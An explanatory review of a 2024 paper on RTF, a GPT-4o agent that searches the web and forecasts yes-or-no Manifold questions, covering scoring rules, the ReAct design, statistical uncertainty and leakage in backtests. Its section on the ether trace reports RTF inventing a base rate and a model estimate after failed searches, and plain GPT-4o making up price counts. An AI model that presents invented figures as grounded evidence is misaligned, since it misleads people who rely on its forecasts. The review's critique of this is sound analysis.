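# Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024)

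## Forecasting questions, scores and the state of the field in early 2024

*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024), by Elvis Hsieh, Preston Fu and Jonathan Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, describes Reasoning and Tools for Forecasting (RTF), a system in which a language model searches the web and then gives a probability for a yes-or-no question about the future. On 201 questions from the betting site Manifold Markets, RTF had an error score of 0.169, marginally better than the 0.172 of the site's users collectively.

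Hsieh, Fu and Chen posted *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* to the preprint server arXiv in August 2024 and a second version on October 31. A third version appeared in November in the proceedings of the Workshop on the Future of Event Detection (FuturED) in Miami. The three versions differ in some details. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also lists the work for 2024 with the same abstract, but under the title *Reasoning and Tools for Forecasting*, which omits "Human-Level", the part of the title that needs the most defending.

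### Questions and markets

One of the 201 questions was whether Congress would pass a bill banning TikTok by April 30, 2024. There is no long series of past votes on banning social media apps, so a statistical model has little data to use. Someone has to weigh the evidence and name a probability, which is called judgmental forecasting. On March 12, Fortune (2024) reported that a House committee had approved the bill 50–0, President Biden supported it, and the full House would vote the next day, but the Senate had no bill of its own yet. The committee vote and Biden's support are reasons to give a high probability, though the lack of a Senate bill with seven weeks left should lower it.

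Such a question also needs a rule for what counts as "yes". The market-data site Struct recorded a real-money market on nearly the same question. The market's rule required both chambers to pass a bill by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on April 30, and a bill that would ban TikTok unless it was sold was enough. Congress passed such a bill on April 23.

A prediction market turns opinions like these into a probability through prices. In the simplest kind, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects the share to be worth 70 cents, so it makes sense to buy at 60 cents and sell at 80. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until few traders expect to profit from either, so people read a price of 65 cents as a probability of 65%. One trader in the real-money TikTok market bought 200 "Yes" shares at 99.9 cents each, which makes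 sense only for someone almost certain that the answer will be "Yes". Manifold uses play money, and a program called an automated market maker adjusts the price as bets come in. In the RTF test, "the crowd" means Manifold's price.

### Scoring a forecast

Write *f* for the forecast probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *n* questions the Brier score is the mean squared gap between them:

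$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who claims to know nothing and says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

If an event has true probability *p*, a forecaster who says *f* can expect a score of

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. The forecaster cannot change the first term. Even someone who correctly forecasts 70% for events with a 70% chance averages 0.21. We therefore cannot rank two forecasters by their Brier scores on different sets of questions, because one set may be easier.

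Accuracy is cruder. It is the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the correct side of 50%:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|h_i - o_i|$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the forecast reduced to a plain yes or no: 1 if *f*ᵢ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose three events all happen. A forecaster who says 51% each time has an accuracy of 100% and a Brier score of 0.240. Another who says 95%, 95% and 45% has an accuracy of 67% and a Brier score of 0.103. The second forecaster's forecasts are far more useful, but their accuracy is lower. Accuracy also does not penalize saying 99% when 60% was right, as long as the forecast is on the correct side of 50%.

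The calibration index addresses a narrower matter, whether events that a forecaster puts at 80% happen about 80% of the time. The analyst sorts *N* forecasts into *K* groups of similar size, from the lowest probabilities to the highest, and computes

$$\text{Calibration index} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N}\,(f_k - o_k)^2$$

Here group *k* holds *N*ₖ forecasts, *f*ₖ is their average and *o*ₖ is the share of those events that happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to five events and three happen, then gives 20% to five others and one happens. The first group is off by 0.2 and the second by 0, so the index is (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.02. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts very useful. If half of all events happen, someone who always says 50% has a perfect index of 0 but a Brier score of 0.25.

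The arithmetic of the Brier score also explains why a crowd usually beats most of its members. Suppose two events both happen. Ann gives them 90% and 50%, and Ben gives them 50% and 90%. Each scores 0.13. Their average forecast is 70% for both events, which scores 0.09, better than either. In general, the score of an averaged forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the individual forecasts. The averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the members do on average, and averaging helps most when people make different mistakes. If everyone makes the same mistake, the average keeps it. Individual errors can also cancel in a market price, though it isn't a plain average because people who bet more move it more.

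The size of the benefit in practice is less settled. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, cite an analysis by the forecasting site Metaculus in which the combined forecast of all users consistently beat combinations of only the best 5, 10 or 30. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites research in which a plain mean or median is often only modestly more accurate than a randomly chosen forecaster, and suggests that people remember the striking successes. Matching a good crowd is still harder than matching a typical person, and "human-level" could mean either.

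### Testing on the past

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. To avoid the wait, researchers can run a backtest, in which they ask questions whose answers are already known and limit the system to information from before a chosen date. Language models make this possible because each has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly end. A model with a cutoff in October 2023 should have no more information about April 2024 than a person had in October 2023.

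The danger is leakage, when information from after the chosen date reaches the system. It can come through the training data, if the stated cutoff is wrong or the questions are too old, or through search. For example, Dennis and Barinka (2024) reported on April 20, 2024, in *Congress puts TikTok divest-or-ban bill on fast track*, that the ban could become law within days. A system forecasting as if on April 15 would have a large, unfair advantage if it found that article.

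Halawi and colleagues describe a subtler leak. A question of the form "Will X happen by this date?" resolves early only if X happens. They simulated forecasts at several dates in each question's life, spacing the dates between the question's opening and its official closing date and dropping any that fell after it had resolved. If they had spaced the dates between the opening and the actual resolution, closely spaced dates would have hinted at an early resolution, and therefore a "yes".

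### Two earlier attempts

Halawi and colleagues were also at Berkeley, and one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, taught the forecasting class that Hsieh, Fu and Chen credit as an inspiration. Halawi's team first tested 14 language models without access to news. Most scored around 0.25 or worse, and the best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208.

They then built a pipeline that follows the same steps for every question. A model writes search queries, some from the question itself and some from sub-questions, such as campaign finances for an election. Two news services return articles. GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system discards those with low ratings and summarizes the rest. The 15 most relevant summaries go into a structured prompt, or scratchpad, that instructs GPT-4 to restate the question, argue for "yes" and for "no", weigh the arguments, and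 then check the result for overconfidence and against base rates (how often such events happen in general).

Halawi and colleagues also fine-tuned another version of GPT-4, training it further on selected examples. They had models write 73,632 forecasts, with reasoning, on older questions. They kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the crowd's forecast and within 0.15 of it, and trained on the 6,000 most recent of these. The final forecast combines three answers from the ordinary GPT-4 and three from the fine-tuned one using a trimmed mean, an average that discounts extreme values.

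On 914 test questions from five platforms, the system had a Brier score of 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149, and an accuracy of 71.5% against 77.0%. The 0.03 gap in Brier score is substantial. The crowd improved on constant answers of 50% by 0.101 and the system by 0.071, about 70% as much. Halawi and colleagues call a margin of more than 0.02 "large" when they compare bare models with the 50% baseline. The system can fairly be described as "approaching" the crowd's performance, though it did not match it.

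The system did score slightly better than the crowd on questions where the crowd's forecast lay between 30% and 70%, with a Brier score of 0.238 against 0.240. Both scores are close to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% always earns, so these were mostly questions on which nobody knew much. Where the crowd was nearly certain, the system did worse than the crowd because it rarely gave very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to hedge. The crowd's accuracy also differed a lot by platform, with a Brier score of 0.104 on Metaculus and 0.200 on Manifold, the only platform in the RTF test. Some of that difference may come from the questions.

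The most useful numbers for judging RTF's design come from Halawi and colleagues' tests of their own pipeline with parts removed. Removing fine-tuning worsened the score from 0.179 to 0.186. Removing the news search as well worsened it to 0.206, about the same as the best model without the pipeline. The news search therefore improved the score by nearly three times as much as fine-tuning did.

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) used a much simpler method. In 2023, Schoenegger and a colleague had found that GPT-4 alone did not do significantly better than always answering 50%. The 2024 study tested whether models, like people, forecast better as a crowd. It put 31 questions from a live Metaculus tournament to 12 different models, three times each, within 48 hours of each question's opening, and took the median of the answers. Nine of the models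 had no internet access. Leakage was impossible because nobody yet knew the answers.

The models' median forecast scored 0.20 and the human forecasters' median scored 0.19. The 925 human forecasters include everyone who made at least one forecast in the tournament, and their medians date from the first days of each question. The difference in scores was far from statistically significant, but with only 31 questions even quite large differences would fail to reach significance, so this result alone is poor evidence that the two crowds were equally good.

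To test for equality directly, Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test, which they had not planned in advance. Such a test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. They chose a conventional "medium" effect size, which came to 0.081 Brier points, and the data did rule out any larger difference. But the human crowd beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.25 − 0.19 = 0.06, so even a forecaster who knew nothing would have been within that margin. Schoenegger and colleagues call the bounds "quite wide" in the preprint and give a similar warning in the published article. The result is compatible with the silicon crowd being as good as the human crowd or a good deal worse.

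It is also unclear whether combining the forecasts helped. GPT-4 alone had a Brier score of 0.15 in this test, GPT-4 with web search 0.16 and Google's Bard 0.19, all numerically better than the median of the twelve, though the sample is too small to separate them. Hsieh and colleagues cite the study as evidence that an ensemble, meaning several forecasts combined into one, outperforms any individual forecasting agent, but the study's table of scores does not support that. In the same table, the model Falcon-180B was better calibrated than GPT-4 but less skilled. Its calibration index was the best of the twelve, 0.027 against GPT-4's 0.075, but its Brier score was clearly worse, at 0.21.

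RTF borrows from both studies. Hsieh, Fu and Chen give the model current information, as Halawi's group did, and combine several forecasts, as Schoenegger's did, though they use only three, all from GPT-4o. They leave out fine-tuning, which they call costly, and the prescribed scratchpad. Using a method called ReAct, the model chooses its own searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again. They also wanted the system to work at least as well if a stronger model replaced GPT-4o, which is easier without fine-tuning because nobody has to retrain each new model.

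## How the RTF agents search, reason and combine forecasts

One of the 201 questions was "Will ETH close above $3700?", which closed on April 30, 2024. ETH, or ether, is the currency of the Ethereum network. FSInsight's *Crypto Survives Weekend Sell-Off, Hong Kong Approves Spot Bitcoin and Ethereum ETFs* (2024) reported a price of $3,100 on April 15, the date RTF had to forecast from. For the answer to be yes, the price had to rise by 19% in 15 days. Hsieh and colleagues published RTF's full log, or trace, only for this question.

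### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines two simpler ways of using a language model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it relies only on its training, so it may state a false fact and then reason from it. An act-only agent can look things up, but it doesn't write down what it is trying to find out or what the results mean. A ReAct agent alternates between writing out its reasoning and looking things up.

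At step *t* the agent has a context, which is everything in front of it so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Each *o* is an observation (text from outside the model) and each *a* is an action. Here *o*₁ is the question about ether. The agent chooses its next action with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the policy π is the language model with its instructions. If the action is a search, the results become the next observation. The agent can also write a thought, *â*ₜ, such as "I need past prices". The thought is added to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), and later steps can use it, but it doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. The loop ends when the agent gives a final answer.

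In Hsieh and colleagues' own formula, the context stops at *a*ₜ₋₁. This is probably a slip, because read literally, it means the agent chooses each step before seeing the result of the previous one, which would defeat the purpose.

RTF uses Google and a Python interpreter in place of the Wikipedia tools that Yao and colleagues gave their agent. That agent could only fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish.

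ReAct had mixed results in its original tests. It beat chain-of-thought prompting at checking factual claims (60.9% correct against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that require combining facts from several pages (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues then examined 50 wrong answers from each method on the multi-page questions. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that found nothing useful, which is worrying for a forecaster that depends on search. The model had trouble recovering after these searches.

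Yao and colleagues also gave the model a few hand-written worked examples, whereas RTF gives its agents instructions but no examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct's gains come from examples that closely resemble the task, not from interleaving reasoning with actions. Its evidence comes from planning tasks, such as a text-based game, so the finding may not apply to web search. If it does, most of the benefit to RTF would have to come from the information it finds rather than from the ReAct format.

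### A planner and its assistants

To call Google's search service, a model needs a technical description of the service's inputs. That description and the raw search results take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Hsieh and colleagues therefore split the work between two levels of agents, all running on GPT-4o. A high-level agent plans, applies the forecasting principles in its prompt and gives the probability. When it needs a search or a calculation, it calls a low-level agent as it would any other tool. The low-level agent uses Google or Python and returns the results.

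The low-level agents also follow the ReAct loop. The FuturED version adds that this "significantly" raises the success rate of calls, because the agents can correct themselves. Presumably a failed call returns an error message, which the agent reads as an observation before trying again. Hsieh and colleagues give no success rates with or without the loop.

A drawback of letting RTF's planner choose its own searches is that it can stop at any point, even if it has found nothing. Halawi's pipeline, by contrast, gathers articles for every question.

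Hsieh and colleagues report two ablations, meaning tests with a part of the system removed:

- Without ReAct's guidance, the system struggled to use its tools, and early mistakes carried over into later reasoning.
- With one agent in place of two levels, the system used up its available text on tool descriptions and failed to make the calls. It often timed out or exceeded the provider's limits on how fast users may send requests.

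Hsieh, Fu and Chen conclude that each component is necessary, but they don't report a Brier score for either test or the number of questions they tried. Timeouts are a good practical reason to prefer the two-level design, but they don't show whether a single agent with shorter tool descriptions would forecast worse. Such an agent seems feasible, since there are only two kinds of tool to describe.

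Hsieh and colleagues call the result of their ReAct ablation consistent with an observation by Yao and colleagues about reasoning errors. But Yao and colleagues were describing a drawback of ReAct. Its rigid format left the model less room to reason, and reasoning errors made up 47% of its failures, against 16% for chain-of-thought prompting. This gives no reason to expect worse reasoning when ReAct is removed.

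Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting does not test the effect of removing the Python interpreter or the forecasting principles individually. The closest scored comparison is GPT-4o with the same prompt and no tools, which scored 0.210 against 0.180 for a single RTF run, but this removes the search, the Python interpreter and the agent loop together.

### The prompt and the three runs

RTF's prompt contains four principles, which a human forecaster would find familiar:

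- **Recent trends.** If recent data exist, assume that the latest value will persist or that the current trend will continue. Over longer periods this may fail, because growth levels off.
- **Base rates.** When an unlikely event has never happened, estimate its probability anyway and don't ignore it.
- **Several independent estimates.** Approach the same quantity in different ways. If the answers are far apart, work out why and revise them, then combine them with a weighted or trimmed mean or a median.
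- **Standard distributions.** If there is good reason to think that the data follow a common pattern, such as a normal, log-normal, power-law or Poisson distribution, use it.

The full prompt evidently contains more than the four principles. GPT-4o's ether forecast, generated from the same prompt, ends with a reference to the aim of minimizing the Brier score, which is not in any of the four.

Three agents forecast each question, and Hsieh and colleagues take the mean or the median of their answers. If the three agents answered 30%, 35% and 55%, the mean would be 40% and the median 35%. The median ignores how far the outlier is from the other two answers, which is useful if the outlying agent made a mistake, but not if it was the only one to find an important article.

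RTF's three agents share one model and one prompt, whereas Schoenegger's silicon crowd had twelve different models. The RTF agents' answers can differ only through chance, for example when one agent words a search differently and gets other results. This randomness depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely next one. At a temperature of 0, the model almost always picks the most likely word.

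The versions of the paper give different temperatures. The August version gives 0.5 for all experiments with GPT models. The body of the FuturED version gives 0.1 for the high-level agent and 0 for the low-level ones, but its appendix still gives 0.5 throughout. The difference matters because averaging improves a score only to the extent that the individual forecasts vary, and low temperatures should make them vary less. The three forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.092, but someone trying to rebuild RTF would not know which temperature settings produced that spread.

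Hsieh and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours to run RTF, 6 to run their reproduction of Halawi's system, and 1 to run each model without tools.

### The ether forecast

RTF received the ether question with nothing under "background" or "resolution criteria". It sensibly planned to look at base rates, then recent news, then a statistical model. It first searched for "historical price data of Ethereum". Google returned snippets (the short extracts shown on the results page), including a line promoting the price-tracking site CoinGecko, a programmer's question about where to get price data, and a 2016 remark that ether has no single official price.

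RTF noted that it needed more specific data and searched for "Ethereum historical price data 2021 2022 2023", leaving out 2024, the most relevant year. This time the snippets gave ether's record high, about $4,800 in November 2021, and some undated prices, including $3,843.49. That price would fit March or late May 2024 but not April, when ether peaked at $3,694.61, according to ConvexTrade's *Ethereum in 2024*. RTF used none of the undated prices and never found out what ether was worth. It did not open any web pages or search for news.

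RTF then wrote down three estimates. It put the base rate at 30% because ether had often traded above $3,700 in the 2021 boom. It raised this to 35% based on recent news, including Ethereum's switch to a new way of validating transactions in September 2022. For the statistical model, it observed that a log-normal distribution might suit the data, added that it had no "precise modeling tools", and put the chance at 40%. Its forecast was the average of the three, 35%.

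RTF had a modeling tool, an agent that runs Python, but never called it. The prompt requires independent estimates, but the 35% is just the 30% with an adjustment, so the base rate counts twice. It was also the wrong base rate, because how often ether was above $3,700 in 2021 has little bearing on whether it will get there from $3,100 in two weeks. How often the price rises by 19% in 15 days would have been a better base rate, but RTF did not have the current price, which it needed to calculate the 19%.

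The two-level design is hard to see in the trace. It shows only one agent's log, and Google's raw search snippets appear there with no sign that a low-level agent read or condensed them. The printed log may omit that agent's work.

GPT-4o without tools also had no data, so it made up counts. It wrote "Let's assume" and listed 50 days above $3,700 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 10 in 2023 up to October. That made 80 days out of 1,003, or 8%. It added 5 points for good news and subtracted 3 for bad, which gave 10%. ConvexTrade's figures imply that ether rose from roughly $1,240 to $2,350 during 2023, so it is unlikely to have spent ten days above $3,700 that year.

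Ether was at $3,014.19 on April 30, according to FRED's *Coinbase Ethereum*, a price series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The answer was therefore no. RTF's squared error was 0.35² = 0.1225 and GPT-4o's was 0.10² = 0.01.

### What a short calculation would have given

A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, because events with a 35% chance usually don't happen. It is fairer to compare the forecast with the probability someone could have calculated on April 15 using the log-normal distribution that RTF mentioned. Under this distribution, percentage changes in the price, rather than dollar changes, follow a bell curve. The calculation requires the current price and a measure of how much the price tends to move.

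For the second of these, traders use implied volatility, which they infer from the prices of options (contracts that pay out if an asset moves far enough). The Block's *ether options implied volatility remains elevated analysts say* (2024) gives 76% a year for ether at the time of bitcoin's "halving", a scheduled cut in the reward for producing new bitcoin, which came a few days after April 15. Volatility grows with the square root of time, so over 15 days a typical move is 0.76 × √(15/365), or about 0.154 on a logarithmic scale. Rising from $3,100 to $3,700 is a move of ln(3700/3100) = 0.177, which is 1.15 times as large. If the price is as likely to rise as to fall, then

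$$P(\text{close above } 3700) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.177}{0.154}\right) \approx 0.125$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The result is about 12.5%, which would have had a squared error of 0.016.

The estimate depends somewhat on its inputs. Ether had traded at $3,252 earlier on April 15, according to The Block's *Bitcoin, ether recover as Hong Kong greenlights spot crypto ETFs*, and starting from that price gives 20%. Using a price of $3,100 and the lower volatility of 65% that The Block reported after the halving gives 9%. All of these estimates are far below 35%.

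If 12.5% was about right, RTF's forecast worsened its expected Brier score by (0.35 − 0.125)², or about 0.05, whatever happened to the price. GPT-4o's forecast barely worsened its expected score, but only because the counts it invented happened to produce a reasonable number.

### How much one trace can show

FutureSearch criticized the trace in September 2024, acknowledging a conflict of interest because it builds its own AI forecasting systems. It objected that RTF had made up both the base rate and the numerical simulation because its searches found no relevant data. It thought a system that works this way was unlikely to outperform even half-decent human forecasters.

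The objection is correct about the base rate. RTF did not run a simulation or claim to, but the 40% it used instead has no more support than an invented simulation result would. ReAct is supposed to prevent this failure. Hsieh and colleagues chose it over chain-of-thought prompting because chain-of-thought prompting, which has no access to outside information, tends to invent things. In the ether trace, RTF had access to outside information but found almost none it could use, and carried on as a chain-of-thought model would.

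Hsieh and colleagues write that GPT-4o alone adjusts its estimate one consideration at a time, so the latest may count for too much, while RTF produces a wide variety of arguments and weighs them reasonably. GPT-4o did go from 8% to 10% this way, but RTF went from 30% to 35% by the same kind of adjustment, and it simply gave its three numbers equal weight.

This trace is not enough to support FutureSearch's broader conclusion that RTF probably can't outperform people. One example cannot represent 201 questions, and Hsieh and colleagues do not say how they picked it. Price questions are also unusually hard for a system that reads only snippets, because the forecast depends heavily on one up-to-date number. For the TikTok question, by contrast, a few headlines about the committee vote and the Senate would have contained most of what a forecaster needed.

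More traces would show how often RTF guesses when its searches fail. Hsieh and colleagues wrote that they would release the full prompt with the code and dataset, but none of these appears to be public. As of July 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, linked to no dataset, model or demonstration. Other researchers can build something similar from the paper's description, but they would have to guess the temperature and write most of the prompt themselves.

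## How well RTF scored against the crowd, and what the test can show

Hsieh and colleagues collected the ether question and the 200 others from Manifold on April 15, 2024, choosing questions that were due to resolve soon. They recorded each market's price as the crowd's forecast and checked the outcomes after the markets resolved. The main text gives a window of two weeks, but the appendix gives a month, from April 16 to May 15. Four of the five example questions in the paper have deadlines of April 30 or May 1, which fit either window.

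Manifold users can ask about anything, including their own lives, so Hsieh and colleagues used a language model to filter the questions. The prompt, printed in the FuturED version, tells the model to reject questions that aren't really yes-or-no forecasts or that concern people it couldn't know about, such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?" They also mention discarding "Is AP Chemistry harder than AP Physics 1?", which has no objective answer.

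Half of the remaining 201 questions were about economics and business (68) or politics and governance (34). Science and technology had 29 questions, arts and recreation also had 29, sports had 16, and security and defense had 13. Only 12 were about health, the environment or the social sciences. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that popular questions like these may not represent specialized fields.

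### The scores

| Method | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd (Manifold price) | 0.172 | 73.8% | 0.0101 |
| RTF, median of three | 0.169 | 72.4% | 0.0137 |
| RTF, mean of three | 0.170 | 73.9% | 0.0129 |
| RTF, single run | 0.180 | 71.6% | 0.0164 |
| Halawi's pipeline with GPT-4o | 0.177 | 68.7% | not given |
| GPT-4o, no tools | 0.210 | 65.5% | 0.0194 |
| Four models, no tools, mean | 0.218 | 62.9% | not given |
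| Four models, no tools, median | 0.228 | 61.3% | not given |
| Llama 3, no tools | 0.256 | 56.2% | 0.0301 |
| GPT-3.5, no tools | 0.261 | 53.5% | 0.0298 |
| GPT-4, no tools | 0.265 | 54.8% | 0.0290 |

Hsieh and colleagues describe RTF's Brier score as comparable to the crowd's and its accuracy as superior. They use the median of the three agents' forecasts for the Brier score and the mean for accuracy, in each case the rule that scores better. Choosing the rule after seeing the scores makes a system look better than it is, though only slightly here, because the mean alone beats the crowd on both measures. The median has the best Brier score in the table but trails the crowd by 1.4 points on accuracy.

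The accuracy comparison deserves little weight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites the RTF paper among those that report accuracy, and says that accuracy can serve as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

A single RTF run does worse than the crowd. It is more accurate than Halawi's pipeline, which Hsieh and colleagues rebuilt with GPT-4o, but its Brier score is slightly worse. Halawi's pipeline combines several forecasts, so it is fairer to compare it with the three RTF agents combined, whose Brier score is better by 0.008. Hsieh and colleagues say that RTF "significantly improves" on this pipeline, but they report no significance test.

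This small gap is also the best evidence about the agent design among the scored results, since both systems use GPT-4o and can look things up. Plain GPT-4o can't look things up, so it could have scored worse only because it lacked the news.

Hsieh and colleagues also draw a conclusion their numbers don't support, that an ensemble helps only if each member is already well calibrated. Averaging improved RTF's score from 0.180 for one run to 0.170, while the average of the four models without tools scored 0.218, worse than GPT-4o alone at 0.210. But they compare RTF's ensemble with a randomly chosen member and the other ensemble with its best member. The four models without tools average 0.248 individually, so combining them improved the score by 0.030, three times the improvement in RTF. The ensemble scored worse than GPT-4o because the other three models were much worse.

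Averaging the three agents' forecasts improved RTF's Brier score by close to the variance of those forecasts, about 0.008, as expected from how the score is calculated.

The crowd had the best calibration. The square root of the calibration index gives the typical gap between a group's forecast probabilities and the observed frequency, which was about 10 percentage points for the crowd, 11 for the RTF mean and 14 for GPT-4o. With five groups of 40 questions, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an index of about 0.004 by chance, so the difference of 0.003 between the crowd and RTF is not very informative.

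### How much could be chance

Hsieh and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a rough check needs only their published figures. For the crowd's accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.738 \times 0.262}{201}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. On another 201 questions of the same kind, the same crowd could easily have scored 71% or 77%. RTF's lead in accuracy is 0.1 points, and a single question is worth 0.5.

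Eight of the eleven accuracy figures can't come from a whole number of correct answers out of 201. For example, 148 correct answers is 73.6% and 149 is 74.1%, so neither 73.8% nor 73.9% is possible. Dropped questions could explain part of this. When a model declined to give a number, Hsieh and colleagues dropped the question for every method, and they don't say how often this happened. But on any shared set of fewer than 500 questions, two different accuracies must be more than 0.2 points apart, so 73.8% and 73.9% can't both be simple counts over the same questions. Perhaps the sets differed slightly between methods. For example, 144 of 195 is 73.8% and 147 of 199 is 73.9%.

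A discrepancy that small could matter for the Brier scores. A lead averaging 0.003 per question over 201 questions is a total of about 0.6. An 80% forecast for something that doesn't happen adds 0.64 to a method's total, so counting one such miss for one method but not another could reverse the ranking.

Even with identical sets, the lead is well within the noise. If *f* is RTF's forecast, *g* the crowd's and *o* the outcome, the difference between their squared errors on one question is

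$$(f-o)^2-(g-o)^2=(f-g)(f+g-2o)$$

The second factor is twice the error of the average of the two forecasts. With Brier scores near 0.17, its typical size is about 2 × √0.17, or 0.8. The typical gap between RTF's forecasts and the crowd's is unpublished, so my figure of 10 percentage points is a guess. With that gap, the typical difference in score on one question is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the standard error over 201 questions is 0.08/√201, or about 0.006, which is twice RTF's lead. Establishing a lead of 0.003 would then take nearly 3,000 questions.

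If RTF and the crowd typically differed by 20 points, the standard error is about 0.011, and a 95% interval runs from RTF being 0.025 better than the crowd to 0.019 worse. RTF could therefore trail the crowd by almost 0.02, and Halawi's group called any margin above that large. It is unlikely to be as far behind as plain GPT-4o, which trailed the crowd by 0.038. An interval this narrow makes the test considerably more informative than Schoenegger's, which could rule out only differences above 0.081.

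These estimates are too generous because they treat the questions as independent. Several of the 68 economics questions may well have depended on the same markets over the same few weeks. Paleka and colleagues warn that one underlying event can settle many questions in a test, so a forecaster who guesses it correctly by luck looks skilled. They recommend testing over several separate periods, but RTF's test covers only one.

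### Manifold as the human baseline

FutureSearch, which criticized the ether trace, also objected to the choice of crowd. It expected that many of the short-dated markets had little trading, which would make their prices easy to beat. A price set by two or three people may be stale or reflect only one person's opinion.

Hsieh and colleagues don't report how many people traded in each market or mention a minimum. Paleka and colleagues found that in the second half of 2024, more than half of the Manifold questions resolving each month had fewer than 12 forecasters. They also say that requiring a minimum number of forecasters tends to remove short-lived questions in particular, which supports FutureSearch's guess. However, their count includes the kind of personal question, such as one about homework, that the RTF filter was meant to remove, so the 201 questions probably had more traders than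 the average Manifold market.

Manifold also seems to be less accurate than Metaculus. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compares 64 questions that appeared on both sites and gives mean Brier scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. The questions were not randomly selected, so the size of the gap may differ on other questions. If the gap were the same on the RTF questions, Metaculus would have scored about 0.149, comfortably better than RTF.

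Hsieh and colleagues defend their baseline by citing a Metaculus analysis in which the whole crowd beat small groups of top forecasters. That analysis is evidence about Metaculus's crowd, but they tested against Manifold's. The Manifold crowd's calibration is a better argument, since badly neglected markets would be unlikely to have the best calibration index in the table.

The test included no individual forecasters, so it can't show how RTF would compare with a typical person or a very good one. A market price can be weak by the standards of forecasting sites and still beat most people who would attempt the same 201 questions. RTF scored roughly as well as Manifold's price, so "human-level" is a fair description only if that price counts as the human level.

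### A test on events that had already happened

FutureSearch's objection about timing is more serious. The crowd's forecasts date from April 15, but the models ran on a later, unstated date, when more information was available. Hsieh and colleagues write as though the two were simultaneous. They say they collected the questions on April 15 and then ran every method on them, "enabling a fair comparison".

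Hsieh and colleagues can't have run RTF in April with GPT‑4o, the model they name, unless they had early access, which they don't mention. OpenAI announced the model on May 13, in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). Without early access, RTF made its forecasts at least four weeks after the crowd did. By then, every question in the two-week window and nearly every question in the month-long one had resolved. The test was therefore a backtest, whose result depends on how well they kept later information away from the agents. The FuturED version, which came out two months after FutureSearch raised the point, reports the same scores and still gives no date for the runs.

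The model's own memory is probably the smaller worry. GPT-4o has a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023, six months before the questions. Hsieh and colleagues checked this by asking it who was appointed Governor-General of Australia in 2024. It replied by stating its cutoff, but answered the same question about 2019 correctly.

One question is a weak check, and a direct question may not elicit what a model learned in training. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Biden met Xi in 2023, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They say they cannot confirm that this was leakage, because in October the press had discussed a November meeting and the model might have guessed the day. Even if it was leakage, it extended only a few weeks past the stated cutoff, which is short of April 2024.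 They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, as the RTF test does.

An agent could also find the crowd's forecast and copy it, which would make comparing the two circular. Hsieh and colleagues report that Google never returned prediction market data in their runs. They were right to check, but they don't explain how they did so, and the claim may not cover news articles that quote betting odds. Copying Manifold's price could explain a tie with the crowd more easily than a win.

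The choice of questions in a backtest can also give away answers. If researchers keep only questions that have already resolved, "Will there be a civil war before 2036?" can be in the set only if the war has started. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had resolved early. RTF's set looks safer, because Hsieh and colleagues say they selected the questions in advance and the published examples have near deadlines.

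### What the date filter may have let through

The main safeguard was a setting in Google's search service that restricts results to pages from before April 15. Such filters let some later information through. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. Google returned a page dated January 14 that mentioned the prize. The ranking of old pages can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

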